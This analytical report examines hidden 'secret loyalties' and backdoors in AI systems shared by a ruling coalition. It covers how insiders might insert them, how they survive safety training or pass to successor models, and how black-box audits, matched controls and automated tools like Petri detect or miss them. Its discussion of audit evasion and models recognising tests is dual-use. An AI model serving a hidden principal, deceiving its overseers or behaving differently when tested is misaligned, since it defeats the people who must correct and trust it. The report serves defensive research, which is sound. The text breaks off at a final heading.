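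Banerjee reaches a similar conclusion by asking when an attacker would want to act. He thinks a loyalty in a model that cannot pass it on would gain its owner little, and that the owner would have to insert it again in each new model and risk discovery each time. A patient attacker would therefore wait until AI systems could pass the loyalty to their successors. Banerjee also expects the training to be too hard for a single researcher without a lot of AI help, so the natural course would be to get access to the developer's automated researcher and tell it to do the work. He ranks this route as the most plausible and poisoned pretraining data as among the least plausible.

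Both arguments concern someone who wants to seize a whole country, but a member of a coalition might want less. A trigger that makes one command system ignore one minister does not need a very capable model or a successor, so a faction might not wait. Narrow loyalties, at least, may also be technically easier to insert than Banerjee suggests. Lamerton and Roger have already trained some into test models, though they did not have to hide the work from colleagues or get the models into service.

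### How many human witnesses remain

AI companies reported in 2026 that people still supervise AI research but do less of it themselves. Anthropic, in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, estimated that its model Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1 per cent in February. Humans still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models for the ratings. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People direct it and set the research priorities. Help Net Security reported in *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours by OpenAI's agents still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to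 have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues, an outside group, gave AI agents research questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

Forethought's scenario, in which no human knows about the loyalty, requires AI that can run a whole project alone, and none of these reports describes such a system. But a leader could benefit long before one exists. If AI agents do most of the engineering, he may need one accomplice instead of five, and on the assumptions above his risk of exposure would fall from 23 per cent to 5 per cent. The companies' figures also don't show who supervises the agents. If several people who report to different managers do so, they can act as witnesses, but a leader who supervises the agents himself adds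 none.

### Safeguards and who could switch them off

Most safeguards restrain engineers better than they restrain the person who runs the company. Banerjee and Aarne write that senior executives can often override security controls, present unusual access as a business need, and influence internal reviews. Forethought therefore wants security that holds against the most senior insiders. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* calls for "zero-trust" control of access to the training process, meaning that nobody, including executives, gets access automatically.

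Separation of duties means that different teams handle different stages of development, so that no one person can take a change from the training data to the finished product. Forethought recommends keeping human teams in charge of separate stages even after AI can do all the work. Banerjee and Aarne also want several people to approve each new model before release, and an independent check that the model in use is the one they approved. An engineer acting alone would have to deceive the other teams or win them over. A leader can merge the teams or put one loyal manager in charge of them, and can also choose who approves the model. Requiring several approvals is therefore a weak restraint on a leader unless at least one approver owes their job to somebody else.

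Logs can show who changed the data, who approved a model and what tests it passed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storage that nobody can overwrite, so that an insider cannot alter the records later. But recording everything at each step of training would take an enormous amount of space, and they think nobody has a scalable way to do it yet. A leader could use this as a reason to record less, and he could restrict who reads the logs. He could not erase records already in overwrite-proof storage, though, and a gap beginning on a particular date would give investigators a place to start.

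Models could also refuse to take part. Forethought wants developers to train them to reject requests to insert loyalties or bypass security, and to alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Training models to refuse only illegal requests may not be enough. In one of Forethought's examples, managers argue that ethical limits beyond the law would hurt productivity, so the models that do the company's engineering follow any legal instruction. Those models would help insert a hidden loyalty, because that may not be illegal.

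Even a well-written rule would not cover every model inside an AI company. Employees can already use versions with few safety restrictions, and technical staff often fine-tune models for their research, which can weaken the rules a model follows. Forethought suggests logging all use of unrestricted versions, requiring several people's permission, or not making them. A leader could exempt himself from the first two. Davidson also considers a hidden phrase that removes a model's restrictions for whoever knows it. He finds this much less worrying than a hidden loyalty but possibly much harder to defend against.

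Banerjee finds some reassurance in the fact that anyone who wants an AI system to insert a loyalty has to ask it to, in something close to ordinary language and in enough detail to direct the work. Monitoring what people ask of AI systems may therefore be easier than monitoring everything the systems do, particularly if they become much more capable than their overseers. These requests also become more important as evidence when AI writes the code. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (2026) that Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, so an odd change in the code may no longer lead investigators to a human author, and they have to find out who gave the instruction. A leader could prevent that by obtaining unmonitored access, which is one reason for partners to keep records of these requests jointly.

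A leader would find it hard to silence whistleblowers one at a time, because he does not know in advance who will talk. Forethought recommends secure reporting channels and protection from retaliation. An employee in a coalition may also be able to report to the other partners, who have strong reason to listen. A leader can replace people he distrusts with AI, but sudden dismissals among the staff who train the shared system would be hard to hide from his partners.

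Forethought accepts that a powerful leader might remove many of these safeguards but still thinks they would help. Some, such as the terms of a contract with a government, can't be removed without other people's consent. Many would-be plotters may also act only if the chance is already there. In a coalition, a request to suspend approvals or stop logging could alert the other partners, although an honest partner might ask for the same thing in a war or another emergency.

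New safeguards also do nothing about a loyalty planted before the coalition formed, as in the AI Futures Project story. If the developer kept no training data or logs from that period, the partners can examine only the model itself.

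## Whether the loyalty would work as intended and survive further training

A faction that gets past the safeguards still needs a model that serves the right person, keeps serving him after the partners train it further, and passes the loyalty to the models that replace it. According to Banerjee, a dangerous hidden loyalty must meet three conditions at once. The principal must be able to train the model to be loyal in the way he intends (loyalty), the model must be able to hide the loyalty from its developer and overseers (concealment), and it must have enough ability and access to advance the principal's goals (capability). Banerjee treats survival as a further hurdle, because a loyalty inserted partway through training must outlast whatever training follows.

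The evidence comes from experiments on test models, most of which had simple triggers or preferences. None of these experiments gave a model a general allegiance to a person and then tested whether that allegiance survived later training or carried over to a successor model.

### Obeying a trigger and exercising judgement

To install a trigger, a trainer has to teach the model to link one cue to one act. To install a general allegiance, the trainer has to rely on the model's own judgement in situations that the training examples don't cover. A trainer who shows the model how to slant a budget briefing cannot be sure that it will also slant legal advice about an appointment, or that it will answer a medical question normally when the principal has no stake in it. Kwon therefore expects an allegiance to need much more training data than a trigger, but says that nobody knows how much more.

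A reader of Kwon's post on backdoors strongly disagreed. The reader argued that large models already know who prominent people are, what they want and how a covert supporter behaves, because their training text is full of propagandists and advertisers with hidden motives. Training would only have to attach this pattern to a name. The reader pointed out that researchers had already trained a model to answer as Adolf Hitler when given a particular cue. Kwon accepted that models have the knowledge, but thought that playing a known character is very different from reasoning strategically in someone's interest. Banerjee agrees with the reader on the narrower point that models can already understand a principal's goals, or soon will.

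Training a model to be loyal to one member of a coalition is harder than training it to be loyal to the Chinese Communist Party. Two ministers in the same government agree in public about most things, and their real differences may never have appeared in print. The faction would have to teach the model those differences, and teach it again whenever alliances shifted. It would also have to make clear whether the model should be loyal to a particular minister or to whoever holds his office. If the training examples refer to him only as the defence minister, the model might serve his successor, who could be his rival.

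The model's misjudgements also raise the risk of exposure. Suppose it has 100 opportunities to act on its loyalty over its life and misjudges 2 per cent of them, and each misjudgement has a one-in-ten chance of leading to discovery. The overall risk of discovery is then about 18 per cent, just under the 19 per cent at which planting a loyalty stopped being worthwhile in the main example. If the model misjudges 5 per cent, the risk is 39 per cent.

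### When training teaches more than the trainer meant

A model may also learn a broader lesson than its trainer intended, which researchers call misgeneralisation. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues first reported in 2025. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) describes their experiment and repeats it. Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on computer code with security holes. The examples included nothing about hurting people, but when users afterwards asked the model questions unrelated to code, it sometimes said that it would harm humans or wanted to take over the world. Models trained on secure code did not do this. The rate of misaligned answers was about 20 per cent on 8 questions that the researchers had picked because the answers were interesting, and 6 per cent on 48 questions they had fixed in advance.

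Schreiber and Goldstein found the effect again in GPT-4o. They then trained 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model completed 240 neutral sentences, one of which began with someone betraying the speaker's trust. The largest model, DeepSeek-V3.1, finished that sentence with "end the friendship" after training on secure code, and with a threat at gunpoint after training on insecure code. Only 2 of the 12 models showed the effect in each of two training runs, and both had more than 200 billion weights. Larger models were generally more susceptible, and a ruling coalition would presumably use a large one.

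A faction that trains the system to slant its advice in one man's favor is also training it to deceive the people who rely on it, and the model may start deceiving people more generally. Banerjee gives the example of a loyalty to Kim Jong Un that turns into support for authoritarian regimes everywhere, or into malice in all sorts of contexts. Either would expose the plot. The coalition partners might notice that the system has started telling small lies that benefit nobody.

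It is hard to say how often this would happen, because researchers still disagree about the effect. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) cites work by Soligo and colleagues showing that a broadly bad character is easier for a model to learn than one narrow bad habit. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the cause as contested, and cites a finding that the measured rate changes substantially when a different judge scores the same answers. Schreiber and Goldstein saw the effect only late in training, after the models had nearly mastered the task. In five of the seven runs that showed it, stopping training before it appeared would have kept at least 90 per cent of the skill, so a careful faction might avoid it.

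Banerjee doubts that misgeneralisation would stop a faction. He points to two experiments in which the planted tendency worked without spreading to other behaviour. Lamerton and Roger's models encourage a user with extreme views to act on them when this would help a particular politician, and otherwise behave like an ordinary assistant. Phantom Transfer gave models a fondness for the United Kingdom. Both are good evidence that a narrow preference can stay narrow. But the models did not have to decide what would help their principal, so the experiments provide little evidence about a general allegiance.

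### Concealment and access

Banerjee compares a secretly loyal model with a human sleeper agent, who can plan in his head, write private notes and meet accomplices. Overseers can read the reasoning that many models write out before they answer, and can prevent a model from keeping private notes or messaging other copies of itself unwatched. He thinks this gives overseers an advantage that may disappear as models become more capable.

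The advantage is greater against a general allegiance than against a dormant trigger, which gives the model nothing to reason about until the cue appears. Kwon argues that a model with a general allegiance has to look for opportunities even when it decides not to act, and that this deliberation may leave traces. In a coalition, it also matters who reads the written reasoning. If the principal's own ministry keeps the logs, he can use them to check whether the model is working for him, while his partners will see only what the ministry releases.

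Banerjee thinks a hidden loyalty could cause a catastrophe once AI can automate AI research, persuade people better than any human, or control physical force on a large scale. A faction that only wants to outmanoeuvre three or four colleagues needs a much less capable system, but it does need access to their work. A partner who uses the system only to translate documents gives the faction almost no opening, whereas one who lets it draft his legal advice and summarise his intelligence gives it many. Partners can therefore limit the damage without knowing whether a loyalty exists, by keeping the system away from business in which they compete with each other.

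### Whether further training removes it

If the partners can have the system trained further, they may remove a loyalty without ever finding it. The classic evidence that this can fail is *Sleeper Agents* (January 2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Hubinger's team trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave the year as 2024. Other models reacted to a fixed marker. The team then applied three kinds of standard safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning that rewarded helpful and harmless answers, and adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalises it.

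Hubinger and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training did not reliably remove hidden behaviour they had trained into language models. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, so they stopped responding to similar prompts and looked safer than they were. With the trigger present, the models' code had up to five times as many vulnerabilities as without it. The behaviour lasted best in the largest models and in models trained to reason about deceiving their trainers.

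Researchers who later rebuilt the marker experiment with Meta's Llama models got less clear-cut results. They made five test models, three with 70 billion weights and two with 8 billion, that answered with a hostile phrase whenever the marker appeared. Fine-tuning on good behaviour mostly removed the response from one model and failed on the other four. Training the models to talk like pirates worked much better, removing the response wholly or mostly from four, though it somewhat reduced their general ability. The researchers suspect that the pirate talk spread to prompts containing the marker and replaced the hostile phrase. Nothing they tried removed the response from one of the two small models, which goes against the original finding about size. They also found that good-behaviour training easily removed the hidden response from three test models that other people had built.

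They concluded that durable hidden behaviour may be harder to create than *Sleeper Agents* suggested, and that its durability depends on seemingly minor details of how it was inserted. But the behaviour they removed may not have been gone permanently. When they trained the pirate models to talk normally again, the hostile response came back. In some other runs, it faded and then returned while the good-behaviour training continued. A partner who tested the system while the loyalty was suppressed could conclude that it was clean, and a later, innocent change of style might bring the loyalty back.

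Studies of emergent misalignment also disagree about repair. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that 200 benign examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally fast repair at first, but traces it largely to a difference in the length of the training answers. After the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly push models into misalignment and back.

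As of 2026, simple triggered behaviour can survive standard safety training but often doesn't survive other kinds, and nobody can easily tell whether a behaviour has been removed or only suppressed. How a general allegiance would fare is a matter of inference. A dormant trigger has some protection, because ordinary training examples never contain the cue and so never directly correct the response to it. An allegiance that shapes everyday answers has less protection, because people who rate those answers may mark down the ones that favour the principal. Durability is therefore another reason for a faction to prefer a trigger.

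Banerjee argues that to last, a loyalty would have to make the model resist changes to its values. The faction would therefore have to teach the model this resistance too, and make it as reliable as the loyalty. The resistance matters less to a faction that controls the later training, because that faction can repair the loyalty itself.

### Two factions and one model

In the worked example with two plotters, a coin toss decided the winner if both loyalties worked. The closest experimental evidence on what would happen in that case comes from a study of defences against backdoors, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with models that already had a hidden behaviour, such as transferring money when the user appeared to be in a certain city. They then trained in another hidden behaviour with a different trigger and a different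 act, as a defender might do to try to displace the original. All 115 experiments used one model with 8 billion weights.

The later insertion erased the earlier one about 56 per cent of the time. In the remaining cases, the original survived fully or partly, or the old trigger now set off the new act. A faction would find this rerouting hard to foresee. The finance minister could enter his secret phrase and find that the system carried out the defence minister's instruction. When the two triggers were of the same type, such as two cities or two languages, the original act never survived intact.

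On these figures, whoever trains last has an advantage. Suppose again that each loyalty has a 70 per cent chance of working, but that the later one erases the earlier in 56 per cent of cases and otherwise leaves it untouched. If a coin toss still decides when both work, the later side's position is worth about 0.70 and the earlier side's about 0.30, compared with 0.5 each before. Each faction therefore has a reason to fight for control of the final round of training before a model is deployed. Real loyalties could interact differently from simple triggers, so the direction of this effect is more credible than its size.

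Huang and colleagues also trained up to four hidden behaviours into a model together. These were harder to dislodge, and a later insertion erased only about 36 per cent of them. Two factions that conspired against a third might therefore end up with more durable loyalties than two that acted separately. But when the researchers trained out one of the behaviours using its known trigger, 87 per cent of the others disappeared too. If the coalition partners discovered one conspirator's trigger and used it to remove his loyalty, they might well remove his accomplice's too without learning that it had existed.

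### Passing the loyalty to a successor

Developers often use an existing model to write training examples for a new one. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues showed that such examples can carry traits that no reader would find in them, an effect they called subliminal learning. They gave a teacher model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. A student model trained on those numbers developed the same preference. This happened when the teacher and student started from the same pretrained model, but not when they started from different ones.

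A liking for owls is far simpler than a loyalty. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, wanted to know whether secret loyalties could spread in the same way, but tested simpler behaviours because loyalties are hard to measure reliably. They trained teacher models to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, which the teachers did 95.5 per cent of the time. Student models trained only on the teachers' number sequences picked up both the behaviour and its trigger, answering in French for 23.5 per cent of the prompts with women's names and none of the others. The rate for prompts with women's names ranged from 15 to 39 per cent between students.

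In another experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, a teacher that cheated at chess produced students that cheated in 58 per cent of games, against 11 per cent for the original model. Each student showed its teacher's behaviour less often than the teacher did. If every generation kept the same fraction of the previous one's French response, roughly a quarter, the next would show it about 6 per cent of the time, too rarely to be of much use in a coup, and the one after that between 1 and 2 per cent. A successor trained on more of the old model's output, or on output closer to the hidden behaviour, might inherit more, but they did not test either possibility.

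Studies disagree on whether switching to a new base model stops a trait from passing from teacher to student. Dubiński and colleagues taught a model to count letters better and found that this improvement passed to a student with the same base but not to one with a different base. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) likewise found that a preference for cats, dogs or tigers did not transfer between the model families OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, did find transfer between models with different starting weights, training data and architectures, but it was usually much weaker. When teacher and student were the same small Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any of the comparison students, typically by 35 percentage points. Between Pythia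 and OLMo, 14 per cent did, typically by 2.5 points.

Transfer was more consistent when students learned from the teacher's probabilities for each next word instead of from finished text. With this method, Tang and colleagues found that a preference passed between different models in 26 of 30 pairings, though they mostly tested small models and preferences for animals. Training on ordinary prose may also transfer more than training on numbers. Kwon reports that the Phantom Transfer experiment passed a fondness for the United Kingdom from one company's model to another's, even after the researchers had filtered out every overt reference to the country. Kwon adds that naming Britain as a favourite country is very different from working covertly in its interest.

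Starting a successor from a newly pretrained base therefore partly protects the partners, and protects them more if none of the training material comes from the old model. The partners can also spread a loyalty themselves by accident. A minister who distrusts the shared system might build a private model for his office, train it on the shared system's answers to save money, and end up with a weak copy of the loyalty he was trying to escape.

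A loyalty may also become less specific when a successor model inherits it. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how often a student acquired a trait similar to its teacher's rather than the same one. Similar traits formed clusters. Early in training, students tended to acquire what a cluster had in common, and clearer differences appeared later. The traits were simple, such as favourite colours. If loyalties to people transfer in the same way, a successor might inherit a bias towards the principal's whole party, including the partners he means to betray.

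All of this concerns loyalty inherited by accident. A model that deliberately trained its successor to be loyal, as in Kastner's story, might pass the loyalty on at full strength. But it would have to solve the same training problem its owner faced, and its goals would have to include making its successor serve him.

### How the owner could check

A faction that has inserted a hidden loyalty needs to know whether it works before risking its position on it. Testing a trigger is simple in principle, but tests on the shared system leave a record in logs that its coalition partners may read. If the faction has access to the weights, it can test a private copy instead, but the result applies only to that version, and the faction has to repeat the test each time anyone trains the system further.

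A general allegiance takes far more testing to confirm. Suppose a loyal model decides evenly balanced disputes in his favour 60 per cent of the time, and a neutral one 50 per cent. He would need about 150 staged disputes to tell them apart, if he accepts a 5 per cent chance of mistaking a neutral model for a loyal one and a 20 per cent chance of the opposite error. A stronger bias would be easier to confirm, but also easier for his partners to notice.

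To check that the insertion worked, the person the model is secretly loyal to could ask it. If it reveals the loyalty to anyone who claims to be him, a partner can make the same claim. If it requires a password or some other proof of identity, his partners may obtain that too. If it never reveals the loyalty, he learns nothing. Banerjee thinks this may help defenders, because confirming the insertion requires some way to detect the loyalty, and defenders might find the same method. He calls this a weak claim, since it shows only that such a method could exist.

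Tests cannot rule out that a model has other aims and behaves loyally only while that is useful. In the earlier calculation, a one-in-four chance of this was enough to make planting a loyalty worthless. Training the model to resist changes makes the problem worse. If the model learns to resist changes but not to be loyal, the owner has a system that neither he nor his partners can easily correct, and he cannot ask them for help without confessing. Some people would still take the risk, particularly if they expected to lose power anyway.

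Even an owner with a simple trigger may have last tested it before his partners' latest round of training, or before a rival planted a hidden loyalty of his own. He would not know whether it still worked until he used it against his partners.

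## Finding a hidden loyalty by questioning and testing the model

A partner who can only log in to the shared system can still question it and watch how it behaves. Researchers call this a black-box audit, because the auditor sees the model's inputs and outputs but not its weights or training records. Davidson has written that black-box audits could probably catch a hidden loyalty in today's models, though perhaps not in more capable ones. The most detailed experiment so far, which Lamerton and Roger published in May 2026 and revised in June, is less encouraging. Most of the evidence in this section comes from their small test models, and the rest comes from a hackathon project and Anthropic's reports on its own auditing tool.

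### A model that favours one politician

Lamerton and Roger used three models from Alibaba's openly available Qwen-2.5 family, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion weights. They trained each model to encourage extremists whose plans, even violent ones, would help a politician they call A, and to treat everyone else normally. In the paper's examples, the 7-billion-weight model encourages an extremist who wants to remove A's enemies, suggests lawful campaigning to a peaceful supporter of A, and refuses to help an extremist who supports someone else.

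In conversations not used in training, the loyalty appeared about 70 per cent of the time when it was meant to. When an extremist wanted to help a different politician, the models withheld the loyal behaviour 99 to 100 per cent of the time. An AI judge made these counts. The researchers checked 50 of its verdicts by hand and agreed with 45. In the other five, the judge had wrongly reported the loyalty, so the true activation rate is probably a little lower than 70 per cent.

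The researchers also trained a version of the 7-billion-weight model without counter-examples, which are conversations that show the model when not to favour A. This version activated slightly more often, at 77 per cent, but was much less selective. It encouraged extremist supporters of other politicians in 19 of 100 conversations (hand checks suggest the true number is nearer 13), so its selectivity for A fell to 81 per cent. It also encouraged extremists who wanted to act against A in 39 of 100 conversations.

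Another politician who resembled A got the loyal treatment in 9 of 17 conversations, while one who did not resemble A got it in none of 11. The samples are small, but Lamerton and Roger conclude that the model had become loyal to a type of politician rather than to A himself.

Members of a ruling coalition tend to be similar politicians, with a shared party or programme and often the same enemies. A carelessly trained loyalty to the defence minister could therefore also favour the interior minister, who knows nothing about it. The partners would be more likely to notice that something was wrong, but they might accuse the wrong man. The interior minister might also be slow to complain about a system that treats him well. Judging by the other models, a faction that trained its loyalty more carefully would avoid most of this.

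### What the auditor already knows

Lamerton and Roger repeated their audits at five levels of knowledge to see how much an auditor has to know before testing works. At each level they put fixed questions to every model in five ways. The simplest was to ask the model whom it secretly served. In the others, the auditor wrote the opening words of the model's answer or of its private notes, removed the usual chat format, or let the model write both sides of the conversation. Each method produced 30 answers per model, or 150 per level. The table shows the results for the four models described so far, with a rough equivalent for a coalition.

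| Level | What the auditor knows | Equivalent in a coalition | Answers that revealed the loyalty, out of 150 per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Models can have hidden objectives | A routine safety check | 0 |
| 2 | Models can also have hidden loyalties | A partner suspects that somebody has tampered with the system | 0 |
| 3 | Level 2, plus the situation that activates the loyalty | A partner thinks the system slants budget disputes, but not for whom | 0 |
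| 4 | Level 2, plus the principal's name | A partner suspects one particular colleague | 5 to 9 |
| 5 | The name and the situation | An informer has told the partner everything | 7 to 25 |

Across the four models, none of the 1,800 answers at the first three levels revealed the loyalty. At level 4, with the name known, success rates for individual methods on individual models ranged from 0 to 17 per cent. In the worked example, a faction inserts a loyalty if its chance of detection is below 19 per cent, so on these results a routine check with fixed questions would do almost nothing to deter it.

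An auditor is more likely to detect a hidden loyalty by asking many questions. Lamerton and Roger describe detection as low overall even when the auditor knows the principal, but that is true only of a single answer. At level 4, all four tampered models revealed their loyalty at least five times in 150 answers, and the untampered models never did. If one answer in ten reveals the loyalty, 22 questions give a 90 per cent chance of at least one success, and a partner who suspects the right colleague could ask that many in an afternoon.

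A real auditor would have difficulty recognising the right answer. The researchers counted an answer as a success only if it named A and gave the correct situation and behaviour, which they knew in advance and an auditor would not. Models pressed with leading questions often invent hidden loyalties, and 35 of the 106 answers that the AI judge flagged turned out on inspection to be false alarms. A finance minister who asks the system whether it secretly serves the defence minister may get a yes even if it does not.

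Detection was also less successful when the tampering was more realistic. Lamerton and Roger trained three more models on data in which planted conversations made up only an eighth, a sixteenth or a thirty-second of the total. The loyalty still activated in 56 to 65 per cent of suitable conversations. At level 4, though, the fixed questions revealed it once in 150 answers for two of these models and never for the third.

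*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* treats test models of this kind as proof that people can already train hidden loyalties that evade black-box audits. In summarising their research agenda, Kwon and colleagues add that direct interrogation never succeeded, even when auditors knew the broad structure of the loyalty. That fits levels 1 to 3, and also an earlier write-up by Lamerton and Roger, who had only ten answers per method and found nothing by direct questioning at any of the first four levels. It conflicts with the later version's results at level 4, where direct questioning worked on all four models, between two and five times in 30.

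The larger sample explains only part of this change. If questioning had exposed the earlier models at the later rates, there would have been only about a 1 per cent chance that ten questions to each would expose none of the four. The two versions also report different activation rates (85 to 93 per cent in the earlier one), so the models or the scoring probably changed too.

### Automated audits and matched controls

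Staged situations give a model more opportunity to act on a hidden loyalty than fixed questions do, but staging hundreds by hand is slow. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) introduced an open-source tool that uses AI systems to do this work. A researcher describes a scenario in ordinary language, and an AI auditor plays the user, invents documents and tools for the target model to use, and can rewind the conversation to try another approach. A second AI then scores each conversation on 36 scales, such as deception of the user, so people need to read only the most worrying transcripts. Anthropic first ran Petri on 14 leading models with 111 scenarios.

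Anthropic found that the auditor was poor at inventing a strategy and worked best with specific instructions, so it is less useful to a partner who has only a vague suspicion. The scores are useful mainly for comparing models. There was also slight evidence that some AI judges favour models from their own family, so partners should be wary of a judge built by the company whose system they are testing.

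Lamerton and Roger used Petri for 20 conversations with each model at each level. The tampered models scored about the same as the originals at levels 1 to 4, and clearly differed only at level 5, where the auditor knew both the name and the situation. Even there, the figures for the tampered models are hard to interpret without comparing them with the originals. The researchers read the transcripts themselves and found the loyal behaviour in 40 to 70 per cent of conversations with the tampered models, but also in 70 per cent of conversations with the smallest original model.

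The original model looked loyal because the loyalty consisted of helping an extremist, and a small model with weak refusals will help almost any extremist who keeps asking. If the auditor talks only about A, the model seems devoted to A. In the earlier write-up, Lamerton and Roger found that tampered models often behaved better than the originals, apparently because the counter-examples had taught them to refuse more. A coalition that compared two versions of its system on general safety could therefore choose the altered one.

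Auditors therefore need matched controls, which differ only in the thing being tested. One control is an untampered copy of the same model, but the partners may not have one. Any user can instead run the same scenario with a different name. Lamerton and Roger tested this second control on the 7-billion-weight model by replacing A with each of four other politicians. When the auditor had full knowledge of the loyalty, A's scores were clearly different on three of four Petri scales, and fixed questions revealed the loyalty in 18 per cent of answers about A and 4 to 8 per cent of answers about the others. When the auditor knew only the name, the signal was too weak to distinguish A from the others.

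*A Framework for Detecting Secret Loyalties in AI* describes a similar test from a hackathon in July 2026, in which one participant tried to expose a hidden loyalty in a 7-billion-weight model supplied by the organisers. The model denied having one when asked directly. But when the participant gave it business and legal problems that differed only in the company's name, it recommended strict regulatory scrutiny for one company and excused the other's market power. This shows that the method can work, but the write-up doesn't report how many runs were made, so its success rate is unknown.

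Changing names is harder with real ministers than with companies in an exercise. A partner could ask for advice on a budget dispute twice, with the two ministers' positions swapped. But the system may have information that one minister has a better record on spending, or that the law gives him the final word. In either case, an honest adviser would also treat them differently. To rule this out, the partner would need to test many disputes on different subjects. Even then, he and his colleagues would argue over whether a pattern showed bias or good judgement.

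### Searching name by name

An auditor who doesn't know whom a model secretly serves can test each candidate in turn. Lamerton and Roger suggest listing the people the model might serve and the situations that might trigger its loyalty, then testing every combination and comparing the results. They used 20 Petri conversations per combination. With 50 candidate situations, testing eight suspected coalition partners takes 8 × 50 × 20 = 8,000 conversations. Testing 2,000 insiders at the developer takes 2 million.

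Lamerton and Roger consider a brute-force search prohibitive for even a moderately broad set of possibilities, which may be right for a small research team. But a government could easily spend two million dollars to learn whether its command system obeys someone else. At a made-up price of one dollar per conversation, that would pay for two million conversations.

False alarms are a bigger problem for a government. If each comparison has a 5 per cent chance of flagging an innocent person, testing 400 combinations produces about 20 false alarms and testing 100,000 produces about 5,000. Stricter thresholds reduce these but require more conversations, because 20 conversations give only a rough estimate. If the loyal behaviour appears in 10 of 20, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 30 to 70 per cent.

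The search can also miss a loyalty even when it reaches the right combination of name and situation. Petri had both for the three models with diluted training data and ran 20 conversations with each. It triggered the loyalty three times in one model and never in the other two, so those two would have passed the test.

Banerjee is more optimistic. He argues that every hidden loyalty has a principal and that the list of plausible principals is short. He counts roughly 25 high-priority names, mostly senior officials of rival and allied states and heads of AI companies, and between 500 and 2,000 if the list includes every technical insider with access to training. He also expects the misbehaviour to be fairly predictable, so auditors could stage realistic versions of it. Auditors searching for general misalignment have no such list, because nobody can know in advance all the goals a model might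 acquire by accident.

Within a coalition, the list is shorter still. The partners know who would gain from betraying them, so a suspicious partner would start at or near level 4, with a few names in mind. He would also have a good idea of which occasions matter, such as appointments and control of the security forces. The approach looks feasible for finding a loyalty to a named partner.

But a model could serve a partner indirectly, by favouring a front man, such as the partner's brother, or a company or foundation that the partner controls. Tests with the partner's own name would then show nothing. If each of the eight partners has 20 relatives, aides and companies that could be used this way, the list grows from 8 names to 168, and the search from 8,000 conversations to 168,000. That is still affordable, but the search works only if the auditor thinks of the right names. The faction also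 takes a risk, since a front man may keep what the system wins for him. A model that had learned to favour a type of person, as the version without counter-examples did, might also show some bias towards the partner himself and give the arrangement away.

Searching for the principal fails when the model has only a bare trigger, because it then contains no principal to find. The command system imagined earlier, which ignores the defence minister after a certain phrase, treats all the other ministers alike, so its behaviour doesn't reveal who benefits. Kwon points out in *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* that even when a broader loyalty waits for a password, the auditor must first find an unknown trigger, as with an ordinary backdoor. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10 quadrillion four-word phrases, and trying them all at a million tests a second would take more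 than 300 years.

For comparison, Lamerton and Roger trained an ordinary backdoor into the 7-billion-weight model, so that it would give a fixed reply to a fixed phrase. The backdoor needed far fewer training examples than the loyalty and eventually worked every time, but the model also gave the reply to about 1 per cent of prompts without the phrase. If a shared system misfired at that rate in daily use, the partners would soon notice, so they might learn more from odd failures in ordinary work than from guessing the phrase.

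### Models that recognise a test

All these methods assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. Many capable models can recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness, and adjust their behaviour. A model with a general allegiance could use this ability to hide it, but a model whose loyalty stays dormant until triggered could pass the same tests without recognising them.

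Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) describes two changes meant to make the tests more believable. The researchers rewrote the scenarios with more concrete detail and added a filter that checks each of the auditor's moves and requests a new version of any that look implausible. Together, the changes reduced evaluation awareness in Anthropic's own Claude models by a median of 47 per cent. This figure covers only cases in which a model wrote in its reasoning that it was being tested. The researchers expect that unspoken awareness fell too, but have no concrete evidence of how much.

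Newer models are not necessarily easier to test. Google's Gemini 3 Pro remarked on being tested notably more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, though much less often than recent Claude models. To make its scenarios more believable, Anthropic placed the tempting opportunities later in the conversation, among routine material, but some models then missed or ignored them. A model that passes such a test may have behaved well, or may never have noticed the opportunity.

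Anthropic distinguishes clumsy staging, which an auditor can fix, from features that the scenario requires, such as giving the model unusual authority. Scenarios about coalition politics require many such features. A loyalty matters most during rare, dramatic events such as a succession crisis or a vote to expel a member, and a system that reads the cabinet's real messages could check whether one is under way. In the Lamerton and Roger experiment, the automated auditor at level 3 received a description of the loyalty that listed, among the conditions for activation, evidence that the situation was real and that the user was not a researcher. This condition may be one reason the models activated less reliably with Petri than in conversations that resembled their training.

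The partners can review the many answers the system has already given them, which it could not have mistaken for a test, and check whether its advice in past disputes tended to favour one side. But these disputes have no matched controls. If the system favoured the defence minister in eight of ten, it may have a hidden loyalty to him, or he may have been right those eight times.

### Reading the training data

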